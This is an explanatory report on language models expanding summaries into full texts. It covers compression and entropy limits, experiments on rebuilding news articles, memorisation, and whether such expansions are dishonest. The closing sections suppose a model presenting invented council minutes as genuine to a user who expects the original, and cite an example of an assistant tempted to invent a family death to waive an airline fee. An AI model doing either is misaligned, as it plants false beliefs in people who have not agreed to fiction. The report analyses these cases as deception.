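# Expanding Summaries Back into Full Text with Language Models

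## What does it mean to expand a summary back into a full text?

Summary expansion is summarising in reverse, producing a long text from a short one. *LCFO* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as one in which the long text has to keep the essential elements of the short text and the logic that connects them. A language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, can do this for prose, dialogue and computer code. The short text may condense a document that exists or once existed, called the original, or it may be a plan for a text that nobody has written yet.

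Here is a summary small enough to keep in view:

> The council met on 4 March. Ortiz proposed opening the library at 10; Lund objected on cost. The motion passed 5-2.

And here is one possible expansion:

> The council met on the evening of 4 March in the town hall. Councillor Ortiz moved that the library open at 10 instead of noon, saying parents with small children had asked for morning hours. Councillor Lund objected that two more hours a day would require another part-time librarian, which the budget could not cover. Ortiz replied that volunteers could cover the desk until the summer. After twenty minutes of discussion the chair called the vote, and the motion passed 5-2, with Lund voting against.

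It reads like a set of minutes, but most of it is made up. The date, the proposal, the objection on cost and the result come from the summary, which also implies that at least seven people voted. The evening, the town hall, the parents, the part-time librarian, the volunteers and the twenty minutes have no basis in the summary. Other inventions are easier to miss. The summary gives no earlier opening time, so "instead of noon" is a guess. The objection on cost suggests longer hours, but the library might have opened at 11 before, or stayed shut on some days. Lund's no vote is also a guess, since people who object to the cost of a motion sometimes vote for it anyway.

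### Compression, encoders and decoders

Much of the vocabulary for this task comes from data compression, which makes files smaller for storage or transmission. Compression can be lossless or lossy, and *Semantic Compression With Large Language Models* (Gilbert, Sandborn and colleagues, 2023) gives image files as familiar examples of both. A PNG file, which is lossless, takes up less space than the raw image, and opening it restores every pixel. Saving a photograph as a JPEG, which is lossy, discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and no program can recover that detail from the file.

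The encoder is whatever produces the short version, and the decoder is whatever turns it back into a long one. In the council example, the encoder is the person or program that reduced the minutes to three sentences, and the decoder is the model that expands those sentences into full minutes. The compression is lossy because the three sentences leave out details that were in the original minutes.

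A language model can decode something as short as a summary because, unlike a JPEG decoder, which follows fixed rules, it brings a great deal of knowledge of its own. The idea that a good guesser can fill in missing text is much older than language models and goes back to Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and supplied the right letter after each wrong guess. Of 129 letters and spaces, the subject got 89 right, or 69%. Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash for every correct guess, keeping only the letters the subject had missed. This "reduced text" contains all the information in the original, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make exactly the same guesses, could use it to recover the passage perfectly. Each dash means that the twin's guess is right, and each letter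 corrects a wrong one.

A language model can serve as the twin. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Arithmetic coding then uses about −log₂ *p* bits to store a token to which the model gave probability *p*. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. The better the model predicts the text, the smaller the compressed file. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) cites a compressed size of around 0.33 of the original for GZIP, a common compression program, and closer to 0.1 for language models on text that resembles their training data, such as Wikipedia.

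That is still lossless compression, because the file records every place where the text departs from the model's best guess, as Shannon's reduced text did. A summary has no such record. When a model expands the council summary, it can use what it learned in training about how council meetings usually go, such as that somebody chairs them, longer opening hours add to the wage bill, and a vote follows the debate. But it has to guess at details the summary left out, such as what Lund actually said, and nothing in the summary corrects a wrong guess.

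A very terse code can be enough for some purposes. In *SemanticZip*, a small pilot with five test cases, Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026) compress a travel request into a few lines that begin "LIS/4d/Oct.early/$mod". A model can usually work out that this means Lisbon, four days, early October and a moderate budget. The code contains no key, so the model relies on its general knowledge of travel and of how people abbreviate.

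### Three requests that sound alike

Suppose somebody gives a model the council summary and asks it to "write out the full minutes". They might want the clerk's actual minutes, word for word, or something close to them. Or they might want any minutes that fit the summary, regardless of what the clerk wrote.

The strictest version of the task is to recover the original text character for character. Gilbert and colleagues had GPT-4 compress excerpts from ten short stories, then asked it in a separate conversation to decompress each result "into its original form". They counted the character changes needed to turn each reconstruction into its source. An ordinary lossless compression program would score zero on this measure, but GPT-4 did not, and its scores varied greatly between excerpts.

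Closeness to the original is a matter of degree, and somebody has to decide which kind of closeness counts. Zou, Tong and Li (2026), in *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, score the same reconstructions for similarity of meaning, for overlap in wording and for the share of the original's names that survive. Trukhina and Vashkelis use a looser standard tied to a purpose. If *x* is the original, *x̂* the rebuilt text and *U* a measure of how well a text serves some task *T*, they require that

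$$U(T, \hat{x}) \ge U(T, x) - \epsilon,$$

where ε is a small allowance for loss. A rebuilt travel request passes if it leads to about as good an itinerary, whatever its wording. Both standards need the original, or at least a record of what was in it, for the comparison.

When someone asks for any plausible text, an expansion succeeds if it contains the summary's claims, contradicts none of them, and reads like the kind of document the person wanted. Many different texts can meet these criteria. *A Noisy-Channel Model for Document Compression* (2009) presents an early formal model of summarising, which treats a document *D* as a summary *S* plus added words, phrases and stretches of discourse. The model assigns a probability *P*(*D*|*S*) to each document that could be an expansion of a given summary. The paper's example starts from the sentence "John Doe has secured the vote of most democrats"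 and adds a contrasting remark about the governor's uncertain support. Another expansion could have added a remark about turnout. Any *D* that is reasonably likely given *S* is acceptable as a plausible text, but only one particular *D* is correct when someone asks for the exact original.

By these standards, the council expansion above works as a plausible text but almost certainly fails as a recovery of the clerk's minutes. We would need to find the minutes to tell how close it comes to them.

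Rinberg and colleagues similarly observe that in lossy compression, a compressed photograph can be compared with the original picture, but text typically has no such ground truth, and chatbot users usually want a good answer more than a particular string of words. This is true of much chat, but less true of council minutes, which record an actual meeting.

### What the short version keeps

The decoder's task depends as much on the input as on the request. A skeleton is a text from which the encoder has deleted words or characters. Zou and colleagues study several ways of making one. Some delete common words first, on the assumption that a reader can restore them, and one removes vowels, so that "documentation" becomes "dcmnttn". Because the remaining text keeps the original wording and order, the decoder's task is closer to repair than to composition. Errors still occur, as in a BBC news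 example where the skeleton kept half of the text and the model restored "general election" as "general Kennedy".

A prose summary keeps the main claims but not the wording, since the summariser has written new sentences. Its omissions are ambiguous, as a skeleton's are. The council summary mentions no comments from the public. Perhaps nobody commented, or perhaps forty people did and the summariser left them out. Stolte and Fetzer (2026), in *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity*, avoid this problem by starting from a structured record, a form with fixed fields, instead of a prose summary. A field can have the value "not discussed", and they instruct the model that writes the dialogue not to mention that subject.

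When an outline describes a text that was never written, there is no original to recover, so a model can only be asked for a plausible text. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this skill separately in *RAVEL*, in a task they call Expand. The model gets an instruction and a detailed outline and has to write the whole piece. In the English version, the outlines average about 240 tokens and the reference texts about 1,550, so the model has to write a text roughly six and a half times as long as the outline. Other tasks in the benchmark have the model fill gaps in an existing text or write without an outline.

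Feng and colleagues built their outlines from finished professional writing, so their test items do have originals. But when a model's version beat the human text in a blind comparison, which happened in 10.5% of cases, they made the model's version the new reference. Replacing the original would defeat the purpose if the goal were to recover it, but it is reasonable when the goal is to write a good text from an outline.

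A code specification describes what a program must do, so a file rebuilt from one succeeds if it behaves like the original, even if the code differs throughout. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) have one model describe a source file in words. A second model writes a new version from that description, the surrounding project and a list of the public names the file must provide, without seeing the original code. The researchers then run the original file's tests on the new version. Small omissions can cause failures that they would rarely cause in prose. Arman and Molybog trace failures to descriptions that left out an exact output string, a needed import (a line that loads other code) or a constraint, such as a rule that an object must never change. Even a near-synonym that nobody would notice in meeting minutes can fail a test that compares strings.

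### What people use expansion for

The most familiar use is drafting. Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest a writing assistant that expands a person's sketch into a longer text, which the person then revises.

Developers also use expansion to make synthetic training data, which is text written by one model to train another. Stolte and Fetzer needed German conversations between clinicians and patients about sexually transmitted infections, each with a correctly completed form. Real ones are hard to get, so they had one model complete the form and a second write the conversation from it, which kept real patients' data out of the collection. They also varied the speakers, style and order of topics. With 51 dialogues in each training set, a model trained on these conversations filled in 64.8% of fields correctly, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on conversations generated with a plainer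 prompt. Expansions used as training data therefore need to vary as well as fit their records.

One summary can be expanded into many different texts. In the pipeline from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), one model writes five to eight paragraphs that treat a false claim as true, along with six to ten key facts. Another model expands this material into about 500 documents of about 110 to 520 words each, ranging in tone from encyclopedic to casual.

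Expansion can restore the stored memory of an agent, a language model that accumulates a long history as it works through a task in many steps. Zou and colleagues propose storing this history as skeletons and rebuilding the full text of a part only when someone requests it. This saves work because most stored text is never requested.

Programmers can regenerate code from a description of it, as Arman and Molybog do, and so find out whether the description was complete.

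The same trick works for judging summaries. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, train a small model to summarise agents' histories and score each summary by what another model can rebuild from it. They cut a history into blocks of roughly 512 tokens and hide half of them. A second model, which does not itself change during training, tries to write the hidden blocks from the summary and the visible remainder. A judge model then checks how much of the hidden content came back (recall) and how much of the rebuilt content the real history supports (precision). The score of a summary *S* is

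$$R(S) = Q(S) - \lambda \frac{|S|}{L_{\max}},$$

where *Q* is the sum of recall and precision, averaged over the hidden blocks, and the second term penalises length, since otherwise the best summary would be a copy of the history. After training, Zhang and colleagues drop the rebuilding step, and the agent simply carries on from the summary. On a set of real software issues, agents with these summaries solved 59% of tasks, against 63% with the full history, while reading 1.09 million tokens per task instead of 4.1 million.

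A model asked to expand a summary may decline on the grounds that it has never seen the original and would therefore be fabricating the text.

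## How much of the original can be recovered?

The objection is right that a model with only the summary cannot work out the exact original. A short calculation shows roughly how much is missing.

### Counting the missing bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a text, written *H*(*X*), is the average number of bits needed to identify the text among all those someone might have written. Conditional entropy, *H*(*X*|*S*), is the average number of bits still needed once the reader has the summary *S*.

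If exactly seven members voted in the council vote, a 5-2 result leaves 21 possible pairs of opponents. Identifying the right pair takes about 4.4 bits if all are equally likely. Knowing that Lund voted no leaves six pairs, or about 2.6 bits.

The summary and the missing bits together must be enough to pin down the original, so *H*(*S*) + *H*(*X*|*S*) is at least *H*(*X*). Rearranging gives

$$H(X \mid S) \ge H(X) - H(S).$$

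A summary can remove no more uncertainty than it has bits. A 1,000-word article has about 6,000 characters, including spaces, and a 100-word summary has about 600. Shannon estimated from guessing experiments that English carries around one bit per character, so the article contains about 6,000 bits and the summary about 600. At least 5,400 bits are missing, which is as much uncertainty as a choice among 2^5400 equally likely articles, a number with 1,626 digits. Real candidates are not equally likely, but there are so many that even the best guess will almost certainly be wrong somewhere.

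A summary probably carries more information per character than ordinary prose, but not enough to recover the original. Text written with 26 letters and a space can carry at most about 4.8 bits per character. Even at that rate, the summary would hold 2,880 bits, and 3,120 bits of the original would still be missing.

The one-bit figure is 75 years old and has held up fairly well. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran a large Llama model over 925 stories from Reddit and measured how well it predicted each token. The average was 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token, which is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character at three to four characters per token. Children's stories were more predictable than the Reddit stories, and poetry was less predictable.

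One bit per character is only a round estimate, however. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that web pages and Wikipedia articles take fewer bits per character as the model sees more of the preceding text, out to about 10,000 characters. Figures also vary between compression programs built on language models. *Llamazip* (2025) reports an average of 2.07 bits per character for its own method, in a discussion of documents newer than its model, and cites 0.84 for an earlier program called LLMZip. Replacing one bit with these figures puts the gap between article and summary at about 11,200 or 4,500 bits, respectively, and either gap makes exact recovery hopeless.

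### Getting close instead of exact

Most people who ask for an expansion would settle for something close. Shannon's rate-distortion theory covers this case, and its central quantity is the smallest number of bits that can keep the average error within a chosen limit:

$$R(D) = \min_{p_{\hat{X}|X}} I(X;\hat{X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})] \le D.$$

Here Δ measures how far a reconstruction *X̂* is from the original *X*, and *D* is the average error the user will accept. The mutual information *I* is the number of bits the reconstruction gives about the original. The minimum is taken over every way of turning originals into reconstructions.

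Coin flips are one of the few cases with a simple answer. An exact record of 1,000 fair flips takes 1,000 bits. If 11% of the entries can be wrong, about 500 bits are enough. With 100 bits, a tenfold reduction like that from article to summary, the best possible system gets about 684 flips right, compared with 500 for pure guessing.

Nobody has a formula like this for news articles, and the answer would depend heavily on the choice of Δ. A 100-word summary is a poor basis for reconstruction if Δ counts wrong characters, but it may be nearly perfect if Δ counts only the main claims, because the summariser used the available words for those claims.

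### Why a natural-looking text strays further

The reconstruction with the smallest average error often doesn't look like a real document. Suppose this council's debates on opening hours last either 10 or 30 minutes, equally often, and the summary omits the length. A decoder built to minimise squared error writes "20 minutes", which is always off by 10, so its squared error is 100. But no real debate lasted 20 minutes, so a reader who had seen enough of the clerk's minutes could tell the text was fake. A decoder whose output must look like the clerk's minutes has to write 10 or 30. It is right half the time and off by 20 the other half, so its average squared error is 200.

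Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this conflict is general. They studied image restoration, where cautious answers look blurred. Many sharp images could have produced the same noisy picture, and the estimate with the smallest squared error is their average, which is usually blurred. Choosing the most likely image doesn't solve the problem either. In a test on images of handwritten digits mixed with some blank images, this method returned more blanks as the noise increased. A model that always wrote the most likely detail would have a similar fault. For example, it might set every council meeting in the town hall.

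In *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, Blau and Michaeli (2019) then added realism to Shannon's formula as a second constraint:

$$R(D,P) = \min_{p_{\hat{X}|X}} I(X;\hat{X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})] \le D, \quad d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \le P.$$

The new term *d* measures the difference between the distribution of originals and the distribution of reconstructions. It is zero when nobody could tell a set of reconstructions from a set of real documents, even if each reconstruction bears little resemblance to its own original. With no limit on *P*, the formula reduces to Shannon's. As *P* shrinks, the decoder needs more bits or has to accept more error. The conflict between accuracy and realism disappears at zero error, since a perfect copy also looks real. It is worst when there are few bits, which is the case when expanding a summary, because a summary is short.

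For squared error, Blau and Michaeli also limit the cost:

$$R(D,0) \le R(\tfrac{1}{2}D,\infty).$$

A decoder can make its output perfectly realistic without using more bits, while at most doubling its squared error. The method in their earlier paper is to draw one candidate at random from all the originals that fit the damaged version, in proportion to their probability. The true original and the random draw vary independently around the average of these candidates, and by the same amount, so the squared error is exactly double that of outputting the average, as in the debate example. Sampling from a language model is a rough version of this procedure.

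Twice the error is an upper limit, and some decoders can do better. But Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, report that the doubling is exact when the whole sequence must look real, not just each symbol on its own, and the encoder and decoder share no random numbers. Both conditions fit summary expansion, because meeting minutes made of individually plausible words can be nonsense, and summaries aren't sent with a random seed.

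The trade-off also applies to text, because the proofs hold for almost any measure of error and of realism. An expansion that reads like full minutes has to contain details the summary lacks, and those details generally make it differ more from the clerk's text than a cautious version would. The cautious version is vague or short rather than blurred, as in "the council discussed the proposal".

The factor of two does not apply directly to text, because it relies on squared error and two sets of minutes cannot be averaged. A weaker form holds for any true distance, such as the number of single-character edits between two texts. By the triangle inequality, a random draw from the plausible originals is on average at most twice as far from the real one as the best single guess is. The usual similarity scores for text are not true distances, so this limit is not guaranteed for them.

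### What survives in news articles

For text, the useful numbers have to come from experiments. Zou and colleagues made their skeletons from BBC news stories, keeping between 90% and 10% of the text. Their deletion rules differ in how much they take account of the text:

- Step deletes characters at regular intervals.
- WordLen removes spaces and vowels first, then short words and the ends of long ones.
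- WordFreq sorts words into three classes by how common they are in English. It deletes whole words from each class in proportion to the class's share of the text, and keeps numerals and punctuation.
- LP divides the cuts among six classes, including punctuation and spaces, so as to lose as little predicted similarity as possible.
- Entropy uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to find the most predictable tokens and deletes those. The result is something like Shannon's reduced text without the dashes.

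Other rules are hybrids that combine frequency and predictability. For the rules that need no language model, Zou and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to restore about 200 articles. For Entropy and the hybrids, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to restore 100 chunks of 512 characters, all from 18 politics articles. They changed models because Google had retired the older version. When they ran the WordFreq skeletons through both versions, the average similarity scores differed by at most 0.016.

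BERTScore, their measure of similarity, compares the tokens of two texts through numerical representations of their meaning in context, and gives 1 for identical texts. Entity recall is the share of the original's names, places, dates and similar items that reappear in the reconstruction. The unsupported rate is the share of such items in the reconstruction that have no match in the original. For a subset of 100 articles, a separate language model, Claude Opus 5, also judged whether particular facts had survived. The results for WordFreq were:

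| Share of text kept | BERTScore | Entity recall | Unsupported rate | Facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

A reconstruction from a tenth of the text loses nearly three quarters of the names and almost nine tenths of the facts, even though its BERTScore is only slightly lower than that of a reconstruction from nine tenths of the text.

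Part of the reason is that fluent news prose gets a BERTScore above 0.8 against other news prose almost regardless of what either text says. Step shows this most clearly. Once it has removed half the characters, the model raters find almost no facts intact in the reconstructions, which still score above 0.8. The useful part of the scale is therefore narrow, and a fall from 0.98 to 0.85 covers most of it.

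The score is also an average over all the tokens in a text, most of which have little to do with any particular fact. When the decoder turned "general election" into "general Kennedy", the sentence no longer mentioned an election, but every other word could still match, so the average would hardly change. Names, numbers and negations are all prone to this kind of error, because a grammatical substitute of the same type leaves the sentence fluent.

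Four annotators, three of them authors of the study, confirmed the loss by comparing 54 reconstructions with their originals, without knowing the deletion rule or how much text had been kept. They labelled three to five facts per text as preserved, distorted or missing. The texts came from LP and a six-class variant of WordFreq. Across both, 52% of facts were preserved when the skeleton kept half the text, 21% when it kept three tenths, and 3% when it kept one tenth. The reconstructions from one tenth still had BERTScores of about 0.84. The sample is small, and the annotators often disagreed on whether a fact was distorted or missing, but they agreed more on whether it was preserved.

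Zou and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 apply the same labels to 5,098 reconstructions. The two models agreed closely with each other, and they agreed with the human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed among themselves. They were somewhat more generous than the humans at the low end. At one tenth, Claude labeled 12% of facts as preserved for WordFreq (the three-class version) and 9% for LP.

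When the skeleton kept only a tenth of the text, the reconstructions usually omitted facts rather than distorting them. The annotators marked 88% of facts as missing for WordFreq and 71% for LP, and confirmed outright inventions in only 4 of the 54 texts. Distortion was more common when the skeleton kept half the text, affecting 35% of facts for WordFreq and 29% for LP. Those reconstructions contained most of the story, but a good part of it was slightly wrong.

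A decoder seems to invent more when it has to produce a text as long as the original. For WordFreq skeletons, Gemini was instructed to restore only the missing parts and add no new meaning. In one run from a tenth of the text, the newer Gemini produced reconstructions about a fifth as long as the originals, and 21% of the names in them were unsupported. For Entropy and the hybrids, the instructions were to write a text of about the original's length. Those reconstructions ran somewhat longer than the originals, and between 53% and 68% of the names in them were unsupported. The realism trade-off would predict this difference, but the deletion rules and source texts also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

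How many names can be recovered depends on what was removed as well as how much. With half the characters gone, WordLen leaves only 13.5% of names intact in the skeleton, but the decoder brings the total up to 76%. WordFreq leaves 61.6% intact but ends at 72.2%, because the decoder restores only about a third of the names that WordFreq deleted. A name without its vowels is easier to restore than a deleted name because it has few possible readings. In terms of the entropy bound, the two skeletons are the same length but leave different amounts of uncertainty about the names. A prose summary that says "a councillor objected" has the same problem as WordFreq, because it leaves no part of the name to work from.

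A better decoder can help to some extent. Zou and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 BBC chunks outside the test set, so that it learned both the style of the articles and the pattern of the deletions. It beat Gemini 2.0 Flash at four of the five retention rates. At a retention rate of one tenth, its BERTScore was 0.883, compared with 0.844 before fine-tuning and 0.853 for Gemini. The comparison favors the small model somewhat, since at each rate the researchers used the deletion rule on which it did best. BERTScore also doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model restored more facts or just wrote more convincing BBC prose.

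The comparison closest to ordinary summary expansion has a similar limit. Gemini rewrote each chunk as a summary of the same length as the skeleton, with instructions to keep all the key facts, names and numbers. These summaries scored lower than the restored skeletons at every length, for example 0.926 against 0.938 for WordFreq at one half, and 0.864 against 0.875 at one tenth. But the researchers scored the summaries without first having a model expand them. The result shows that rewriting loses wording that deletion keeps. It doesn't show whether a full text expanded from a good summary would contain more of the original's facts than one restored from a skeleton. BERTScore would be a poor way to test this with gaps this small.

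### When the model already knows the text

All these limits assume that the missing bits have to come from the summary, but a model's weights can supply them too. If a model has memorised a published text, the summary only has to identify it. Picking one text out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, and a 100-word summary contains about 600. Given a one-line description of the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, a model may write out Austen's first sentence word for word. The entropy bound still holds, but *H*(*X*) is small for a decoder that has already memorised the text.

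In the BBC experiment, articles could usually be identified from reconstructions that had lost most of their facts. Zou and colleagues used each article's reference summary as a query to search the 200 reconstructions. When WordFreq had kept only a tenth of the text, the reconstructions had about one fact in eight intact, but a simple word-matching search still ranked the right article first 98% of the time.

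Memorisation therefore makes tests on famous works unreliable. If a model expands a summary of a well-known story and produces whole phrases of the original, a tester can't tell whether it reconstructed them or recited them from memory. The same doubt applies to Gilbert and colleagues' short-story excerpts, if GPT-4's training data included the stories, and to the BBC articles, which come from a research collection published in 2006. When a decoder restores a name that WordFreq deleted, it may have inferred the name from the rest of the article, used general knowledge of British politics, or memorised the article itself. Zou and colleagues warn that overlap with public text may make their task easier than it would be on private or specialised documents. General knowledge can also make a reconstruction less faithful, since a model may add something true about a real person that the original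 never mentioned.

Compression gives a rough way to check for memorisation, because a model needs very few bits to encode a text it has memorised. *Llamazip* proposes using this to detect whether a document was in a model's training data. However, formulaic text also compresses well, even when the model has never seen it. Testing on documents written after the model's training data ends is safer. Scheibner and colleagues included BBC articles in their study partly because the dates make this possible. With older texts, a tester can change the names and figures before making the summary. If the original names reappear in the expansion, the model had memorised them.

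## Is it dishonest to write out a text whose original the model has not seen?

Unless it has memorised the text, a model cannot give anyone the exact original. Some would say that it is therefore dishonest for the model to write a full version at all. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. It is dishonest to present something as true without knowing that it is.
2. Writing an expansion means presenting it as the original.
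3. The model cannot know the original.

So writing an expansion is dishonest.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. Because of the missing bits, the model cannot know the original. The rule against presenting as true what one doesn't know is stricter than everyday standards, but even a looser rule would make it dishonest for a model to call its expansion the clerk's own minutes, since that is almost certainly false. The argument therefore depends on whether writing an expansion means presenting it as the original.

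Every expansion involves making things up, as a novelist does. This is dishonest only if the text is meant to pass as real, as a forgery is. The word "fabrication" makes this distinction easy to overlook because it covers both.

### Lying, deceiving and asserting

On the usual definition, you lie if you say something you believe to be false with the intent to deceive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), this requires a statement, so nobody can lie by leaving something out.

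Deception covers more than lying. In *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, Ellin says it includes true statements that mislead, actions that give a false impression, and deliberate silence that leads somebody to a false conclusion.

Philosophers disagree about whether a liar has to intend to deceive. Suppose a defendant denies a theft that the whole court has just watched on video. The defendant fools nobody and doesn't expect to, but most people would still call the denial a lie. *Lying and Deception* reports that several philosophers now reject the requirement that a liar intend to deceive, and cases like this are a common reason.

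Without that condition, a definition of lying needs some other way to exclude an actor who confesses to murder on stage. The usual answer is that the actor isn't asserting anything. Gottlob Frege compared assertions on stage to stage thunder, which is only apparent thunder. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan gave a more exact test in 1977. Roughly, you assert something if you state it under conditions that you believe justify your listener in thinking both that you accept it and that you want them to think you do. A theatre audience has no such justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as an open question whether lies must be assertions, but anyone who says they needn't be still has to explain why the actor isn't lying.

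A sincere assertion is a statement that a speaker presents as true in their own voice. The speaker need not believe it, so a lie can be a sincere assertion too.

These definitions refer to belief and intent, and people dispute whether a language model has either. But the objection assumes that a model can be honest or dishonest, so it is fair to answer on the same assumption.

### Applying this to the council minutes

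Suppose a trainee clerk gives a model the council summary and writes, "I know you haven't seen the real minutes. Write a full set that would fit this, so I can practise the format." The model produces the version given earlier, in which Ortiz replies that volunteers could cover the desk until the summer. By Chisholm and Feehan's test, the model has not asserted that Ortiz said this, because the trainee asked for invented detail and has no reason to think the model believes Ortiz said it.

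The trainee then asks whether Ortiz really offered volunteers. The honest answer is that the model made the volunteers up. If it says yes, it is being dishonest, because it is now making a sincere assertion. The text it wrote out made the same claim about Ortiz, but the trainee is entitled to rely on the claim only when the model makes it in answer to the question.

The model does make sincere assertions of its own when it introduces the draft. It can truthfully say "Here is a version that fits your summary," but not "I have restored the original minutes." Even without an introduction, handing over the draft implies that it meets the request, so the model would have misled the trainee if it had changed the vote to 4-3 without saying so. But it can check the draft against the summary without having seen the original.

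People with strict views on lying often accept this kind of arrangement. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a personal code that allows fewer white lies than many good people tell. But it permits lying in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and often break their promises, because the players have all agreed that what they say may be false.

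### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and it sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people set for themselves. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This rules out even white lies, such as claiming to love an unwanted present.

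However, the rule covers only sincere assertions. Anthropic contrasts these with performative assertions, which both parties know don't directly express the speaker's own views. If a user asks for a persuasive essay, Claude isn't lying when it argues for a position it doubts, though it might add a caveat. The same applies when a user asks Claude to play a role, or even to lie to them.

An expansion written on the trainee's terms fits this description at least as well as the essay does. Claude may disagree with an essay it writes, but it usually has no view on whether Ortiz mentioned volunteers. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, because the context is clear and the user can ask what Claude thinks of it. The trainee can likewise ask Claude about the volunteers.

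Read literally, the definition of a performative assertion would excuse some lies. A defendant's false denial is still a lie, even if everyone in court knows it is not an honest view. Unlike the denial, the essay and the expansion are excusable because somebody asked for them knowing that they would not express the writer's honest views.

Anthropic applies its honesty principles only to Claude's own assertions, and judges tasks that involve deceiving other people by the harm they could do. In discussing such tasks, it says Claude should not produce deceptive artifacts, including deceptive essays and summaries. Forged minutes would break this rule even if Claude had been entirely open with the person who requested them.

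The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has an example even closer to expansion, under a heading about fabricating facts. A user writing a satirical article asks for made-up government statistics, and the approved reply gives an unemployment rate of 2.3%. OpenAI explains that this isn't lying if the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". For most unclear requests, the same version advises the model to make an attempt and say what would improve it.

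It also ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, even a hedged wrong one, when a model is uncertain. If "write out the full minutes" is a question about what the minutes said, this ranking favours declining, because the model's answer would almost certainly be wrong somewhere. The ranking doesn't apply if the user is asking for a draft, since a draft has no single right answer. Training that rewards models for admitting ignorance may make them more likely to mistake a request for a draft for a question about the original.

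OpenAI has since revised the document several times. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) for August mention clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values, including honesty and transparency. But CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what people want rather than taking their words literally. CNA adds that models should be transparent about what they know and do not know. A model can meet that standard and still write the draft if it mentions that it hasn't seen the minutes.

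The satire example dates from before these revisions. But in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI seems unlikely to have reversed its position on requested fiction.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the October 2026 version in which a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means. Customer service explains that only bereaved travellers qualify. OpenAI forbids ChatGPT to invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. Unlike the satirist, who knows that the unemployment figure is made up, the airline's agent would believe that the death was real.

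### Thucydides and his speeches

Ancient historians had a similar problem. Thucydides, who wrote about the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC, included dozens of speeches in his history and explained how he composed them (1.22). He had heard some himself and learned of others from informants, but neither he nor they could easily remember the exact words. He therefore had each speaker say what he thought the situation called for, while keeping as close as possible to the general sense of what the speaker had really said. In this report's terms, the general sense was the summary that he expanded into a speech.

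This disclosure excuses the wording, because anyone who has read 1.22 knows that Pericles' funeral speech is not a transcript. Thucydides repeats the hint when he introduces speeches, usually with the Greek word *toiade*, "things of this kind". He also limits the method to speeches. For events, he says he did not think it right to write down whatever the first informant told him, or how things seemed to him.

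The disclosure does not excuse a speech that departs from the general sense, and it does not help a reader tell which points came from a witness and which came from Thucydides. The two parts of his rule can also conflict, since people don't always say what a situation calls for, and classicists still argue about which part he followed more closely. The Melian Dialogue, a long private exchange between Athenian envoys and the leaders of a small island that Athens wanted to subdue, is an especially hard case. Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a critic in the first century BC, objected that Thucydides was in exile at the time and had not heard the talks. If no witness told him what the two sides said, he had no general sense to keep to, and the disclosure in Book 1 could not make up for that.

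Unlike Thucydides' readers, who had only the finished speeches, the trainee clerk can check the draft against the summary line by line. People who read the funeral speech in an anthology may never see Thucydides' notice.

### When the requester thinks the text is genuine

Now suppose a resident who missed the council meeting pastes in the same summary and writes, "Give me the full minutes." The resident may assume that the chatbot can look up council records, or that expanding a summary recovers the original text. If the model returns a paragraph without comment, the resident will probably believe that Ortiz offered volunteers, and may bring it up at the next meeting. The objection is right in this case, because the model has in effect presented its expansion as the original.

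The model's text can be dishonest under the same definitions that cleared the trainee's draft. If the model can see from the request that the resident expects the real minutes, it is making assertions by Chisholm and Feehan's test. Those assertions are not performative, because both speakers would have to know that they were, and the resident doesn't. Anthropic defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that someone has not consented to, and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. The resident has not consented to being given false beliefs. Keeping quiet about the invention would not be a lie in the Stanford Encyclopedia's sense, but Ellin would call it deception if it was deliberate. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, it would be "lying by omission", since the missing information would materially change what the resident believes.

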